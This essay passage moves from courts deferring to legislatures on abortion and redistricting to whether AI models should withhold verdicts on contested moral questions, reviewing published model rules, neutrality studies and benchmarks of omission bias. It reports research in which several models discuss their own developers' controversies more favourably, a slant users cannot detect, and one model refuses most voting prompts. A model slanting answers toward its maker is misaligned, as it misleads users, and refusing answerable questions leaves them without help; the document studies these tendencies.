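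Smith (2017), in *Undemocratic Restraint*, takes this criticism seriously but thinks the justices have sometimes made the problem worse by relabeling prudential, or self-imposed, limits as constitutional requirements. Congress can override a prudential limit with an ordinary statute, but it cannot override a constitutional one.

In some of Smith's examples, the Court did hand the decision to Congress. In 1989 it held that federal judges could not hear certain state-law claims alongside a related federal claim, but noted that Congress could change this, which Congress soon did. In 1973 it refused to let state employees sue their states under the federal wage law unless Congress authorized such suits in "clear language". Congress did so the next year. But in the 1990s the Court decided that the Constitution itself barred Congress from authorizing these suits, so the authorization no longer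 had effect.

Smith concludes that restraint serves democracy better when judges openly impose it on themselves than when they attribute it to the Constitution. That seems right, but it shows only that Congress can reply, and Smith acknowledges that Congress sometimes stays silent, by choice or through inertia.

### Abortion after *Dobbs*

*Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022) is the best-known recent example of a court handing a decision to legislatures. Mississippi had banned most abortions after fifteen weeks of pregnancy. Five justices overruled *Roe v. Wade*, and Justice Alito wrote for them that it was time to return the issue "to the people's elected representatives." Chief Justice Roberts preferred a minimalist ruling that upheld Mississippi's law without deciding whether to overrule *Roe* entirely. The majority therefore deferred to legislatures, but did so in a very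 broad decision.

Justice Kavanaugh, who joined the majority, wrote that the Constitution is "neither pro-life nor pro-choice" and that the Court must be "scrupulously neutral". The three dissenters replied that the Court was taking sides against women who wanted to use a right they had held for fifty years. They asked whether Kavanaugh would also call it neutral to let New York and California ban all the guns they wanted. The Bulwark's *The Supreme Court Says It’s Neutral. It’s Not* also objects that deciding which interests the Constitution protects takes substantive judgments about liberty, equality and personhood.

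The dissenters were right that ending a right is not neutral between the people who have it and the states that want to restrict it. But Kavanaugh could still be right that the outcome was now open, even if he was wrong about neutrality. The states' later actions support him in some places but not in others.

By the end of 2023, fourteen states were enforcing bans at nearly every stage of pregnancy. But in August 2022, about 59% of voters in Kansas rejected an amendment that would have removed protection for abortion from the state constitution. Michigan's voters added such protection to their constitution that November, and Ohio's did so a year later. In Florida, 57% voted for a similar amendment in 2024, but it failed because it needed 60%.

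In Kansas and Michigan the handover was about as real as one can be, because voters soon voted directly on abortion. It was much less real in Wisconsin, where doctors stopped performing abortions for more than a year because of an 1849 statute. Nobody had made a new decision, and the statute was passed about seventy years before women there could vote. In 2025 the state's highest court held that later laws had replaced it. Arizona faced a similar problem with an 1864 law, but its legislature repealed the law within weeks of a court ruling that revived it.

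Mississippi is in between. Its legislature passed a near-total ban in 2007 that would take effect if *Roe* fell, so elected representatives had made a decision, but when it had no immediate consequences. Mississippi's voters could not respond as Michigan's did, because a 2021 court ruling had disabled the state's citizen initiative process.

Alito argued that the people affected would be heard, since women cast 55.5% of Mississippi's votes in November 2020. That is an important difference from *Giles v. Harris*, in which Justice Holmes told Black men who could not vote to seek help from the voters. Still, women disagree about abortion, and those who need one at any given time are a small minority. Opponents of abortion would add that the fetus is also affected and has no vote. Whether the legislature hears everyone affected therefore depends partly on who counts, which is much of what the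 two sides disagree about.

The same disagreement extends to the harm caused by waiting. A pregnant woman in a state with a ban can't wait for the next election, so she has to travel, find pills or continue the pregnancy. An opponent of abortion would say that *Roe* had done worse harm to the unborn for 49 years.

### When the recipient drew the map

Handing off a decision is harder to defend when the recipient created the problem. In *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019), voters challenged two congressional district maps. North Carolina's Republicans had drawn one to win ten of the state's thirteen seats, and Maryland's Democrats had drawn the other to take a seat from Republicans. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that federal courts cannot hear claims that a map unfairly favors a party.

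Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the ruling did not condone extreme partisan maps. He named others who could act against them, including state courts, voters who set up independent commissions, and Congress. Justice Kagan replied in dissent that politicians who benefit from such maps are unlikely to change them.

Events have mostly supported Kagan, though not everywhere. Michigan's voters, for example, had already given the job of drawing districts to an independent commission. The US House twice passed bills to require such commissions, but both failed in the Senate. North Carolina's supreme court ruled against partisan maps in 2022, then reversed itself in 2023 after an election changed its majority. The legislature drew a new map, and Republicans went from seven of the state's fourteen congressional seats to ten. North Carolina's voters could not create a commission the way Michigan's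 did, because the state does not let citizens put constitutional amendments on the ballot themselves.

Justice Sotomayor's dissent in the Supreme Court's *Allen v. Milligan* (2026) describes how Alabama redrew its congressional map. After the 2020 census, the legislature drew seven districts, one with a Black majority. A federal district court held that the map probably violated the Voting Rights Act and ordered a second district in which Black voters could elect a candidate of their choice. The Supreme Court let the state use its map in 2022 but ruled against it in 2023. The legislature then got an explicit chance to fix the map, but it passed another one without the second district. The speaker of the state house said that the ruling had been five to four, so "just one judge" needed to see things differently.

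The district court found that the legislature had discriminated on purpose, and the 2024 election used a court-drawn map. On April 29, 2026, the Supreme Court changed the legal test in *Louisiana v. Callais*. Challengers must now offer an alternative map that serves all of the state's legitimate aims, including its political goals, "just as well" as the state's own map. Under *Rucho*, federal courts will not stop legislators from seeking a partisan advantage, and legislators can now cite that advantage as a reason to reject a map that would give Black voters another district.

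According to Bloomberg Government's *Justices Clear Path for Alabama GOP to Use New Voter Map* (2026), the Court lifted the order against Alabama's map on May 11 and sent the case back. The district court blocked the map again on May 26, and a week later the justices paused that ruling too, with three dissenting. Martin and Totenberg's *Supreme Court reinstates Republican-favored Alabama congressional districts* (2026) reports that the map has six Republican-leaning districts and one Democratic-leaning district, while the alternative had five safe Republican seats.

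The majority said that the district court had "interposed itself" into an election under maps chosen by elected representatives, and that the judges had mistaken a legal disagreement for racial hostility. Legislators can honestly think that a court is wrong, and judges should be slow to infer bad motives from that alone. But that does not make the legislature a suitable body to hand the decision to.

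The problem here is that the party in control of the legislature gains from the map it draws, not that legislatures fail to act. The Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court clears the way for Alabama to redraw congressional map* reported that Republican-led states including Louisiana, Florida and Tennessee rushed to redraw their maps after *Callais*. Alabama's state legislators do not run in the congressional districts, but their party's candidates do, and the legislators also draw their own districts. Unlike Giles, Black voters in Alabama can vote, but they are asking for help from a legislature that has refused them twice.

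Waiting harmed voters in 2022 and again in May 2026. That May, people in four districts voted in congressional primaries, but their votes did not count because the state had to hold those primaries again in August.

The justices also do not always defer to whoever drew the map. In *Callais* they ruled against a map that Louisiana's legislature had passed. The majority could answer that Louisiana had relied on race, which the Constitution restricts, and that no one had shown that Alabama did. The Bulwark argues that this makes formal neutrality about race a constitutional value that outranks others, such as minority voters' representation. That ranking may be correct, but it needs a separate defense, because deference to elected legislatures cannot justify it.

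### Leaving it to the parties

Sometimes a judge is unsure what law and justice require, and no suitable body can take over the question. For such cases, Barzun and Gilbert (2021), in *Conflict Avoidance in Constitutional Law*, propose that the judge rule against the party who could more easily have avoided the conflict. Suppose a school disciplines a student for wearing a shirt with a Confederate flag. The judge would ask whether the student could have expressed herself another way or changed schools, and whether the school could have kept order without banning the flag.

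The idea comes from accident law. Nelson and Schwartzman (2023), in *Second-Order Decisions in Rights Conflicts*, illustrate it with a crash that causes $100 of damage. One driver could have prevented it for $20 and the other for $30. Making the first driver pay gives drivers in that position a reason to take the cheaper precaution. Applied to constitutional rights, the rule makes judges decide the present case, but it hands later decisions to the parties by encouraging them to settle future conflicts privately.

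Nelson and Schwartzman object that avoiding conflicts "preserves the status quo." How much someone loses by avoiding a conflict depends on which alternatives already exist. If a florist refuses to serve a same-sex wedding in a city with many other florists, a court will probably rule against the couple. After enough rulings like that, couples would have a right to equal service only where a florist had something close to a monopoly. The same reasoning would have required a judge to ask what other transportation Rosa Parks could have used in Montgomery in 1955.

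Barzun and Gilbert do not claim that their rule is neutral between values, and they would not apply it to racial segregation, which they consider an easy case. That answers the Parks example for a judge today, but many judges in the 1950s found segregation a hard question. Nelson and Schwartzman also deny that lawsuits are like accidents. A lawsuit can give people with little political influence a place to make their case, and it may help them win public support even if they lose. If Nelson and Schwartzman are right, a rule that discourages such conflicts may close the one forum where these people can expect a reply.

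Another possible tie-breaker is to let the legislature win. Nelson and Schwartzman note that this would be easier to apply than comparing the costs of avoidance, but they do not endorse it or any other rule. They argue that choosing a tie-breaker takes a value judgment. Even a judge who flipped a coin would first have to decide that neither side had the better argument.

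## What an AI system does when it withholds judgment on values

Companies that build AI models face a version of the judge's problem. Users ask about abortion, war and taxes, and the company has to decide in advance how its model should respond.

OpenAI revised the Model Spec, its published rules for its models, on October 29, 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI's models should still approach questions objectively by default. A user or developer can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that they want one from what it thinks they would like to hear. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully follow the rules.

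Under the previous version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a model asked whether euthanasia should be legal was to describe laws, social norms and different cultures' views without taking a stance. OpenAI made an exception for fundamental violations of human rights, so the model was to state clearly that slavery and genocide are wrong. The company acknowledged that its models might still stay neutral on things some people consider immoral. It justified this neutrality on the grounds that forming opinions is a core part of human autonomy and that an assistant's goal is "to assist humanity, not to shape it." In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the two versions similar in philosophy.

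Anthropic's equivalent document is a constitution for its Claude models. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) quotes a passage from it in which Anthropic says it wants Claude, by default, to be "unbiased and even-handed" on political and social topics and to deserve the trust of people across the political spectrum. Trust is a different reason for restraint from autonomy, because a model could give opinions that left everyone free to decide for themselves and still lose the trust of half the country.

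### Refusing, surveying and answering narrowly

When a user asks whether eating meat is wrong, a model can withhold its verdict in several ways. It can refuse to discuss the question, much as a court can decline to hear a case. It can also survey the main arguments on each side and stop there. Judges rarely do this, because they must normally rule after summarizing the arguments.

Or the model can answer only a narrow part of the question, an approach close to judicial minimalism. It might describe how most chickens live on commercial farms, or point out that people who object to all avoidable animal suffering will find it hard to defend eating those chickens.

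OpenAI treats refusing to discuss a topic very differently from surveying the views on it. In 2025 it wrote that refusing to discuss a polarizing topic "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative", which is almost word for word what critics of restraint claim. Its example, a model that declines to tell a user about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, is convincing because China censors the subject, so a refusal helps keep a user there uninformed. The claim is much weaker as a general rule. Someone who has read three articles about abortion this week loses little when a chatbot declines to answer, and has no reason to conclude that its developer likes the current abortion law.

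### Whether a neutral answer is possible

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that no answer can be completely neutral. The ideal of neutrality itself promotes certain values, such as tolerance and civility. A moderate view is still a political position, so a model halfway between left and right is not neutral. Even "not taking any action or position implicitly favors the stronger side" (citing Iwasa). They add that nobody can fully verify neutrality, since an answer's consequences are uncertain and a developer's intentions are hidden. Neutrality is also technically difficult because training data and the people who help to train models have biases. And because models generate text partly at random, a model that was neutral on average could still give slanted answers in particular conversations.

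The claim that silence helps the stronger side is a form of the causal claim and has the same gap, because it depends on what the silence is compared with. Like the father in Montefiore's example, a silent model helps the stronger side only in comparison with stepping in for the weaker one. If the model would otherwise have repeated the majority's opinion, its silence helps the weaker side.

Fisher and colleagues follow Raz, who thought that neutrality could be a matter of degree, and propose eight ways for developers to approximate it. They rate each for usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and user agency, meaning the user's freedom to get the information they want.

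| Technique | What happens | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model does not answer. | Usefulness, user agency |
| Avoidance | The model gives related information instead of an answer. | Clarity, user agency |
| Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all reasonable views. | Safety, clarity |
| Output transparency | The model labels any slant in its answer. | Safety, fairness |
| Uniform neutrality | The model gives much the same answer whatever it knows about the user. | User agency |
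| Reflective neutrality | Each user gets a model that shares their leanings. | Safety, fairness |
| System transparency | Users learn about the model's overall leanings. | Safety, fairness |
| Neutrality through diversity | Users can choose among models with different leanings. | Safety, clarity |

Two examples show how restraint can favor existing arrangements. A refusal may keep members of a minority from learning their rights. And if a user asks what share of the budget should go to schools, a model might avoid the question by stating that the current share is 30%, which the user may take as a recommendation. The current figure is usually the easiest fact to find, so avoiding such questions this way will tend to favor the status quo.

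### Answers that both sides approve of

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of these difficulties by asking people to rate the answers. It defines a neutral answer as one that gets as much approval as possible from both sides of an issue while keeping their approval balanced. In an invented example, supporters and opponents of gun control rate three answers on a scale from 0 to 1.

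| | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Answer B | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Answer C | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Both sides prefer answer B to answer C, so C is ruled out even though it is perfectly balanced. Supporters prefer A to B and opponents prefer B to A, so both of those remain. B is the neutral answer because it has the smaller gap between the two sides. A refusal can fail this test even though it favors nobody, because both sides may prefer another answer.

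For their experiment, Stray and colleagues chose 20 issues that divide Americans, including abortion, gun control and immigration. They adapted ten questions on each from Reddit posts, some neutral and some emotionally or politically charged. Five models (versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama) answered every question in their usual way. For each question, GPT also wrote one answer for each side and a balanced answer, which gave each side a short paragraph and closed with a sentence acknowledging trade-offs and reasonable disagreement. There were 1,600 answers in total. Each of the 7,434 participants, all in the United States, gave their position on four issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it.

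On every issue, at least one answer won high approval from both sides, and the balanced answers were most often the neutral ones. The two sides' approval of balanced answers differed by less than 5% on average. Taking the participant's own side would have raised approval by less than 10%. The usual answers of every model except Grok pleased liberals more than conservatives. Approval was lower when the question was charged.

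This is good evidence that people who disagree about an issue can trust the same answer. It neither supports nor undermines the causal claim, because participants rated the answers but did not report whether they had changed their minds or behavior. Approval from both sides also leaves out people on neither side. For example, people abroad who hope to immigrate to the United States did not rate the answers on immigration.

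### When a refusal fails the test of neutrality

For *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues relied on experts instead of the public. They interviewed people from fields such as intelligence, journalism and law, and turned their reasoning into rules that depend on the type of question. If a user asks what should be done, the model has to present the sides in a balanced way without steering. If the question contains a false premise, the model has to correct it without overcorrecting. If the user asks for an argument for one side, the model can write it and remain neutral, but refusing to engage with the perspective counts as a failure of neutrality.

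That last rule makes sense if one looks at many conversations together. A model that writes essays for higher taxes but refuses to write them against favors one side, even if each refusal sounds modest. Fisher and colleagues make the same point about one-sided refusals.

Two experts separately applied the rules to about 160 pairs of questions and answers. Their agreement was 0.72 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. This shows that trained people can apply the rules fairly consistently, but not that the rules are right. Goldfarb and colleagues write that reasonable people can disagree about where to draw the lines. Their standard gives little help to a user who wants the model's own verdict, since it calls for a balanced answer to questions about what is right.

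### A user asks whether eating meat is wrong

Suppose the model answers the question about meat with a balanced survey. Most people in most countries eat meat, so eating meat is clearly the social status quo.

Whether restraint helps preserve the status quo depends on the alternative it is compared with. Suppose 1,000 meat eaters ask a model whether eating meat is wrong. With invented numbers, 20 would give up meat within a year if the model refused to answer, 40 if it surveyed the arguments, 70 if it said that eating meat is wrong, and 10 if it said that there is nothing wrong with it. Surveying the arguments would then favor the status quo compared with calling meat eating wrong, but work against it compared with refusing to answer or saying that nothing is wrong with it. Something like this is plausible because people see others eating meat every day and seldom hear the full case against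 it.

The company that writes a model's rules can be at fault, so we can assess responsibility without deciding whether anyone can blame the model. The company can change the model's answers, and it knows that users will ask whether eating meat is wrong. As with judges, it is harder to establish what duty the company has. Users can fairly expect an honest account of the arguments, so a company whose model left out the suffering of farm animals would let them down. It is much less clear that the company owes a verdict to users or to the animals. A critic who thinks it does has to argue that eating meat is wrong, and seriously enough to outweigh the reasons for holding back.

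The exemptions strengthen the endorsement claim, because without them the model would survey views even on practices its developer hated. If a model states flatly that slavery is wrong but describes both sides of the debate about meat, users can reasonably infer that the developer puts the two in different classes. The developer has judged, roughly, that a decent and well-informed person could defend eating meat, though this falls short of approving of it. Someone who thinks factory farming is as bad as slavery can fairly complain that the developer has rejected her view.

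### An assistant in 1850

If an AI assistant had existed in the United States in 1850, when slaveholders held about 3.2 million people there, a user might have asked it whether slavery was wrong. Suppose the assistant gave a balanced survey. Ministers quoted scripture on both sides, planters argued that the economy depended on slavery, some politicians favored gradual emancipation, and abolitionists wanted slavery to end at once. The answer ended with the observation that reasonable people disagree.

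The survey could have weakened or strengthened support for slavery, depending on the reader. In Charleston, where a mob had burned abolitionist mail in 1835, it would have given white readers antislavery arguments that local officials tried to keep out. A Bostonian who subscribed to an abolitionist newspaper would mostly have learned the planters' case from it. Compared with a plain statement that slavery is wrong, the survey probably would have helped slavery in both cities, unless the plain statement had led southern states to ban the assistant.

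The claim that the company is responsible is much stronger here than in the case of meat. The user might own slaves or have to help catch someone who had escaped, because the Fugitive Slave Act of that year let federal marshals call on bystanders. The company could not plead ignorance, since abolitionists had been publishing the facts for decades. If it could have told a slaveholder the truth but chose to describe a debate instead, it shares some of the blame for what the slaveholder did next, though far less than the slaveholder.

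The survey still does not endorse slavery, but it presents slavery as a question on which reasonable people can disagree, and this wrongs enslaved people even if no reader changes their mind. The damage comes mostly from the closing sentence, which says that reasonable people disagree. An abolitionist might also summarize the planters' arguments in order to answer them, but would never add that sentence. The balanced answers in Stray and colleagues' experiment ended with a similar one. Such an ending is fine for a question about carbon taxes, but someone has to decide which questions it is appropriate for.

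### How a survey draws on what prevails

OpenAI's 2025 rules would have prevented this mistake, because they required models to say that slavery is wrong. But a company writing such rules in 1850, with customers in both the North and the South, would very likely have left slavery out. OpenAI could reply that its exemption covered violations of human rights, whether or not they were popular, which is a better principle than counting opinions. Still, somebody has to decide which practices violate human rights, and in 1850 many of the people making that decision would have denied that slavery did.

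The choice of views to include raises the same problem. In 2025 OpenAI told models to give views attention in proportion to "their level of acceptance and evidential support." Evidence can help establish whether chickens feel pain, but not how much their pain matters, so a model has to weigh views on the moral question mostly by their acceptance. If 5% of people think that eating meat is wrong, a strictly proportionate answer of 400 words would give their view 20 words. OpenAI also asked for the strongest arguments on each side, which should keep a model from applying proportionality so literally, but the two instructions are in tension.

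Fisher and colleagues would include all reasonable views, and they admit that people disagree about what is reasonable. They relate their proposal to "Overton pluralism", named after the Overton window, the range of opinions the public finds acceptable at a given time. Immediate abolition was well outside that range in South Carolina in 1850.

Balanced approval protects small minorities better, because it gives both sides equal weight however few people are on one of them. But Stray and colleagues chose issues on which the public was already divided. When nearly everyone accepts a practice, few people are left to rate answers from the other side, and researchers are unlikely to pick the issue. A similar study in 1850 that surveyed white voters but not enslaved people might have found an answer that North and South both liked, perhaps one resembling that year's Compromise, which included the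 Fugitive Slave Act.

The written record that a model learns from has the same defect. Several southern states made it a crime to teach enslaved people to read. Frederick Douglass had published an autobiography in 1845, but far more of what was in print came from people who had never been enslaved. A developer could have corrected for this by giving extra weight to the people affected, or to countries such as Britain, which had already abolished slavery in most of its empire. But the developer would then have had to judge whose views matter, which is much of what the survey was supposed to avoid.

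### The case for withholding a verdict

If an assistant in 1850 had been required to state its verdict on slavery instead of giving a balanced survey, it would have given whatever verdict it happened to reach. Critics of the 1850 survey tend to assume that the assistant would have condemned slavery, but one trained on American books and newspapers, whose maker had southern customers, might well have defended slavery or advised patience. A balanced survey would have been better than either of those answers.

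OpenAI mainly argues that the user should keep the decision. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that OpenAI's models need to understand human values so that they can use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. But the new Spec also warns, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, that a model that privately decides "what future society should choose" undermines human agency. The model may point out consequences the user has overlooked, but it should not treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide as the user's decision.

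This argument resembles the one for leaving a question to a legislature and has a similar weakness. It works well when the decision mainly affects the user, but is less persuasive when others bear the consequences and can't take part, as with the slaveholder's slaves or farm animals. Giving an opinion also doesn't take the decision away from anyone, just as a friend who says over dinner that eating meat is wrong doesn't stop others from ordering it.

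A widely used model differs from a friend mainly in how many people it reaches. Finke and Casper point out that people have diverse biases, whereas hundreds of millions of copies of a model share the same ones. This could matter because, by Condorcet's theorem, the majority of 1,001 independent people who are each right 60% of the time is almost never wrong. If they all adopt the answer of a model that is right 80% of the time, each person is right more often, but the majority is right only 80% of the time.

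Dworkin's doubts about applying the theorem to moral questions count against these figures, but the worry does not depend on the exact numbers. When everyone relies on the same source, few people are left to notice its mistakes. Abolition was once a minority opinion, and it might have spread more slowly if most Americans had taken moral advice from one assistant that rejected it.

Some evidence also suggests that models' opinions can favor the companies that make them. Finke and Casper had 21 models from seven companies discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI tended to discuss their own company's controversies more favorably than other companies'. The researchers found no such evidence for Alibaba, Meta or Google. Users could not detect this bias in ordinary conversations; it appeared only in a large statistical comparison.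 The experiment concerned corporate reputations, not ethics. It also gives a reason to distrust a model's survey of different views, because a hidden slant can distort a summary too, while an openly stated opinion is at least easy to recognize.

Entrenchment would be less of a danger if people used several models that gave different verdicts, an approach Fisher and colleagues call neutrality through diversity. But Stray and colleagues would prefer an information source that everyone trusts to rival sources, each trusted by a different hostile group, although they do not think every AI model has to be neutral. A mixture might work, with a few widely trusted models that withhold verdicts and others that openly argue for a position.

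### What evidence would decide between the two worries

Models that withhold judgment may help existing practices continue, while models that give verdicts may entrench a single view. Both worries assume that models have some influence. Stray and colleagues cite experiments in which conversations with a model changed people's political attitudes, even when nobody intended to persuade them. It is harder to determine how long such changes last and whether they add up across a society.

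In a randomized trial, researchers could assign people to a model that refuses moral questions, one that surveys views, one that gives verdicts, or no model at all, and compare their opinions and habits a year later. If people whose model surveyed views changed their habits less than people who had no model, the critics of restraint would have good evidence for their causal claim. If they changed more, the claim would be wrong for surveying views, though it might still be true of refusals. The researchers could also test the endorsement claim by asking participants which practices they thought the model's developer approved of.

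To test for entrenchment, researchers would need to measure the spread of opinions as well as the average. Worry about entrenchment would be well founded if people who got verdicts from a model came to agree with it and with one another, and then responded more slowly to good new arguments. Researchers would ideally assign whole schools or towns to each model, because people also influence their neighbors.

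It would also help to know what verdicts models tend to reach. Researchers could train a model only on text from before 1850, ask it about slavery, and repeat this for other practices that people later condemned. If such models' answers nearly always matched the prevailing opinion of their time, a rule that models should state their verdicts would probably protect existing practices more than silence does. If the models often reached the later view instead, the case for withholding verdicts would be considerably weaker. Tests of whether today's models favor inaction and existing arrangements are also relevant.

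## Tests of whether AI models favor inaction and existing arrangements

Even when a company tells its model to withhold verdicts on contested questions, the model may lean toward inaction in the judgments it does give. Researchers have begun to test for this. Like Ritov and Baron's experiments on people, their tests have to separate a preference for doing nothing from a preference for existing arrangements.

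### One deer, two questions

When a model advises against euthanizing an injured deer, the advice may reflect an objection to the killing or a preference for doing nothing. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, try to tell these apart by asking about every choice in two ways. In their example, a driver has hit a deer, which lies suffering on the road, and a friend in the car knows how to kill it humanely. In one version, the friend is waiting for the driver's word, and the question is whether the driver will tell the friend to go ahead. In the other, the friend is about to act, and the question is whether the driver will stop the friend. Answering "no" means doing nothing in both versions, but the deer goes on suffering in the first and dies quickly in the second.

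A model that answers "yes" to one version and "no" to the other has a consistent view about the deer. Two identical answers mean that its preferred outcome changed with the framing. Lee and colleagues therefore calculate three rates, which add up to 100%:

- The omission bias rate is the share of scenarios in which the model answers "no" twice.
- The action bias rate is the share in which it answers "yes" twice.
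- The frame-consistent rate is the share in which it gives one "yes" and one "no".

Their benchmark, OMIT, has 218 such scenarios. The table gives the results for the eight models in the main test. Numbers ending in B are model sizes in billions of adjustable values.

| Model | Omission bias | Action bias | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 30% | 5% | 66% |
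| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 5% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11% | 5% | 84% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 27% | 8% | 64% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 17% | 1% | 82% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45% | 2% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |

The larger model had less omission bias in all three families, but there were only three pairs, and the models in a pair may differ in training as well as size. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest omission bias but was not the most consistent model, because it leaned toward action.

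A model that answered at random, with a 72% chance of saying "no" each time, would show 52% omission bias, 8% action bias and 40% consistent answers, which is not far from Llama 3.1 8B's results. Some of what looks like a moral preference in the smallest models may be little more than random answering weighted toward "no".

The scenarios are also unusually hard. Lee and colleagues had a model answer 657 candidate scenarios as each of five kinds of moral philosopher, and kept those in which at least two of the five consistently favored opposite outcomes. Average omission bias was about 30% on the scenarios they kept but 17% on a random sample of all the candidates. The rates in the table therefore overstate how often these models would show the bias on moral dilemmas in general.

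### Prompts that help and prompts that backfire

Lee and colleagues tried four ways of reducing omission bias. Telling the models to think step by step cut the average from 30% to 14%, and having them state a moral principle before answering cut it to 21%. Both prompts made the models more consistent but also increased action bias. With step-by-step thinking, Gemma 3 27B's omission bias fell from 30% to 4% while its action bias rose from 5% to 23%, so it mostly exchanged one bias for the other.

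Omission bias rose under the other two prompts, to 40% when the models had to argue against their own tentative answer and to 57% when they had to imagine the same situation with the default reversed, an exercise much like Bostrom and Ord's reversal test. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model that has already leaned toward inaction then finds reasons for it. This explanation fits the results, since both prompts began by asking for a tentative answer, but the experiment did not isolate the effect of that step.

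Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in *CogBias*. Warning three models about unreliable mental shortcuts slightly lowered their accuracy on a group of judgment biases that includes status quo bias. The group also covers anchoring, sunk costs and neglect of base rates, so the result is weak evidence about status quo bias in particular.

### Comparing models with people

People have an omission bias too, so a model might have learned it from human writing. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found that the bias was stronger in models than in people. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes the study's four experiments. In one, 285 Americans and four models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) judged 13 moral dilemmas about issues such as assisted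 suicide and whistleblowing. The models endorsed inaction more often than the people did, whether or not acting meant breaking a moral rule.

In another experiment, with 474 new participants, the researchers reworded the dilemmas to separate a preference for inaction from a preference for answering "no". The models showed both biases, while people's answers changed much less with the wording. The models showed both again on everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly, but the human participants showed neither.

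In the last experiment, Cheung and Maier's team looked for the source of the biases by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1: one with only its basic training on text, one that its developer had trained further to be a chatbot, and one that other researchers had trained on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot version had strong biases. Maier told Dolan that training a model toward what a company and its users consider good chatbot behavior had, paradoxically, induced them. The experiment covered a single family of models, but if the finding holds more widely, developers could not say that their models merely reflect humanity's caution, because their own training would have added to it.

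### A habit of saying "no"

In OMIT, inaction is always the answer "no", so the omission bias rate cannot distinguish a bias toward inaction from a bias toward the word "no".

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) shows how much the words "yes" and "no" can affect a model's answer. Huang tested ten models on 20 moral dilemmas, using 23 configurations that differed mainly in how much reasoning they requested. Some questions asked whether the model approved of a course of action, and others asked whether it opposed it. Huang also varied which answer was listed first and sometimes replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. From these combinations, Huang could calculate separately how strongly a model favored a particular word, a position in the list, and approval or rejection itself, with each bias scored from −1 to 1.

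Huang found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, without extended reasoning, had a pull of 0.70 toward the word "no" and 0.21 toward whichever answer came last, but almost none toward rejecting things. Lee and colleagues included Sonnet 4.5 in a supplementary test, where it answered "no" twice in 18% of scenarios and "yes" twice in fewer than 1%. Their instructions list "no" after "yes", so both of the pulls Huang found would raise the model's omission bias. But the imbalance in OMIT is far smaller than Huang's figures would suggest, so the size of such effects evidently depends on the questions and the format.

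GPT-5.6 Luna showed almost no preference between "yes" and "no", so it would have passed a standard check. But with neutral labels, it had a pull of 0.42 toward the affirmative verdict when Huang requested no reasoning. A model like that might agree to a proposed change and, if asked the opposite question, also agree to leave things alone.

Other formats have similar problems. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that relabeling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's moral judgments. They concluded that some earlier findings about models' morals do not hold.

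Huang addressed this by letting the models answer in their own words and having other models classify the decisions. The models committed to a course of action in 97.5% of their answers, and two families of classifiers agreed on 99.3% of the answers that both had scored. Nobody seems to have tried this method on the deer dilemma. A researcher could present both versions, ask what the driver should do, and see whether the preference for inaction persists. A simpler check would be to ask "Will you let your friend go ahead?", so that "yes" means inaction. The reworded dilemmas in Cheung and Maier's second experiment suggest that some preference for inaction would remain, at least in chatbots of that generation.

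### Nine models vote in Switzerland

A preference for inaction would not necessarily protect existing arrangements. In the deer example it protects whatever is already under way, including a killing. Referendums come closer to the critics' concern, because a vote against a proposal usually leaves the law as it is. (There are exceptions. Switzerland's Covid-19 Act was already in force when the Swiss voted on it, and a majority against would have ended it.)

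In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) told nine leading models to vote on 48 Swiss federal proposals, using the official booklets for votes held between March 2021 and March 2026. The main test used only the booklets' short summaries, in German. Grok 4.20 voted yes on 3 of the 48 proposals and Mistral Large on 8. Six other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, voted yes between 45% and 65% of the time, which is not significantly different from half. Barmettler left Gemini 3.1 Pro out of the comparison because it refused to vote in 98% of cases. It refused only 13% of the time when it got the full booklet.

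To check whether Grok and Mistral were favoring one political side, Barmettler separated the 23 proposals on which yes was the progressive vote from the 17 on which yes was the conservative vote. Grok opposed 91% of the progressive proposals and 94% of the conservative ones, while Mistral opposed 78% and 88%, respectively. Neither difference is statistically significant. With only 40 proposals, the test could miss a modest political lean, but such a lean could not explain why Grok opposed more than 90% of both groups.

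The two models also weren't simply following public opinion, which would have led them to protect an existing law only when most voters wanted to keep it. Barmettler's figures imply that voters accepted 22 of the 48 proposals, so someone who always voted no would have sided with the majority 26 times. Grok sided with the majority 29 times. GPT-5.4 did so 47 times and voted yes on 23 proposals, so it accepted change about as often as Swiss voters did.

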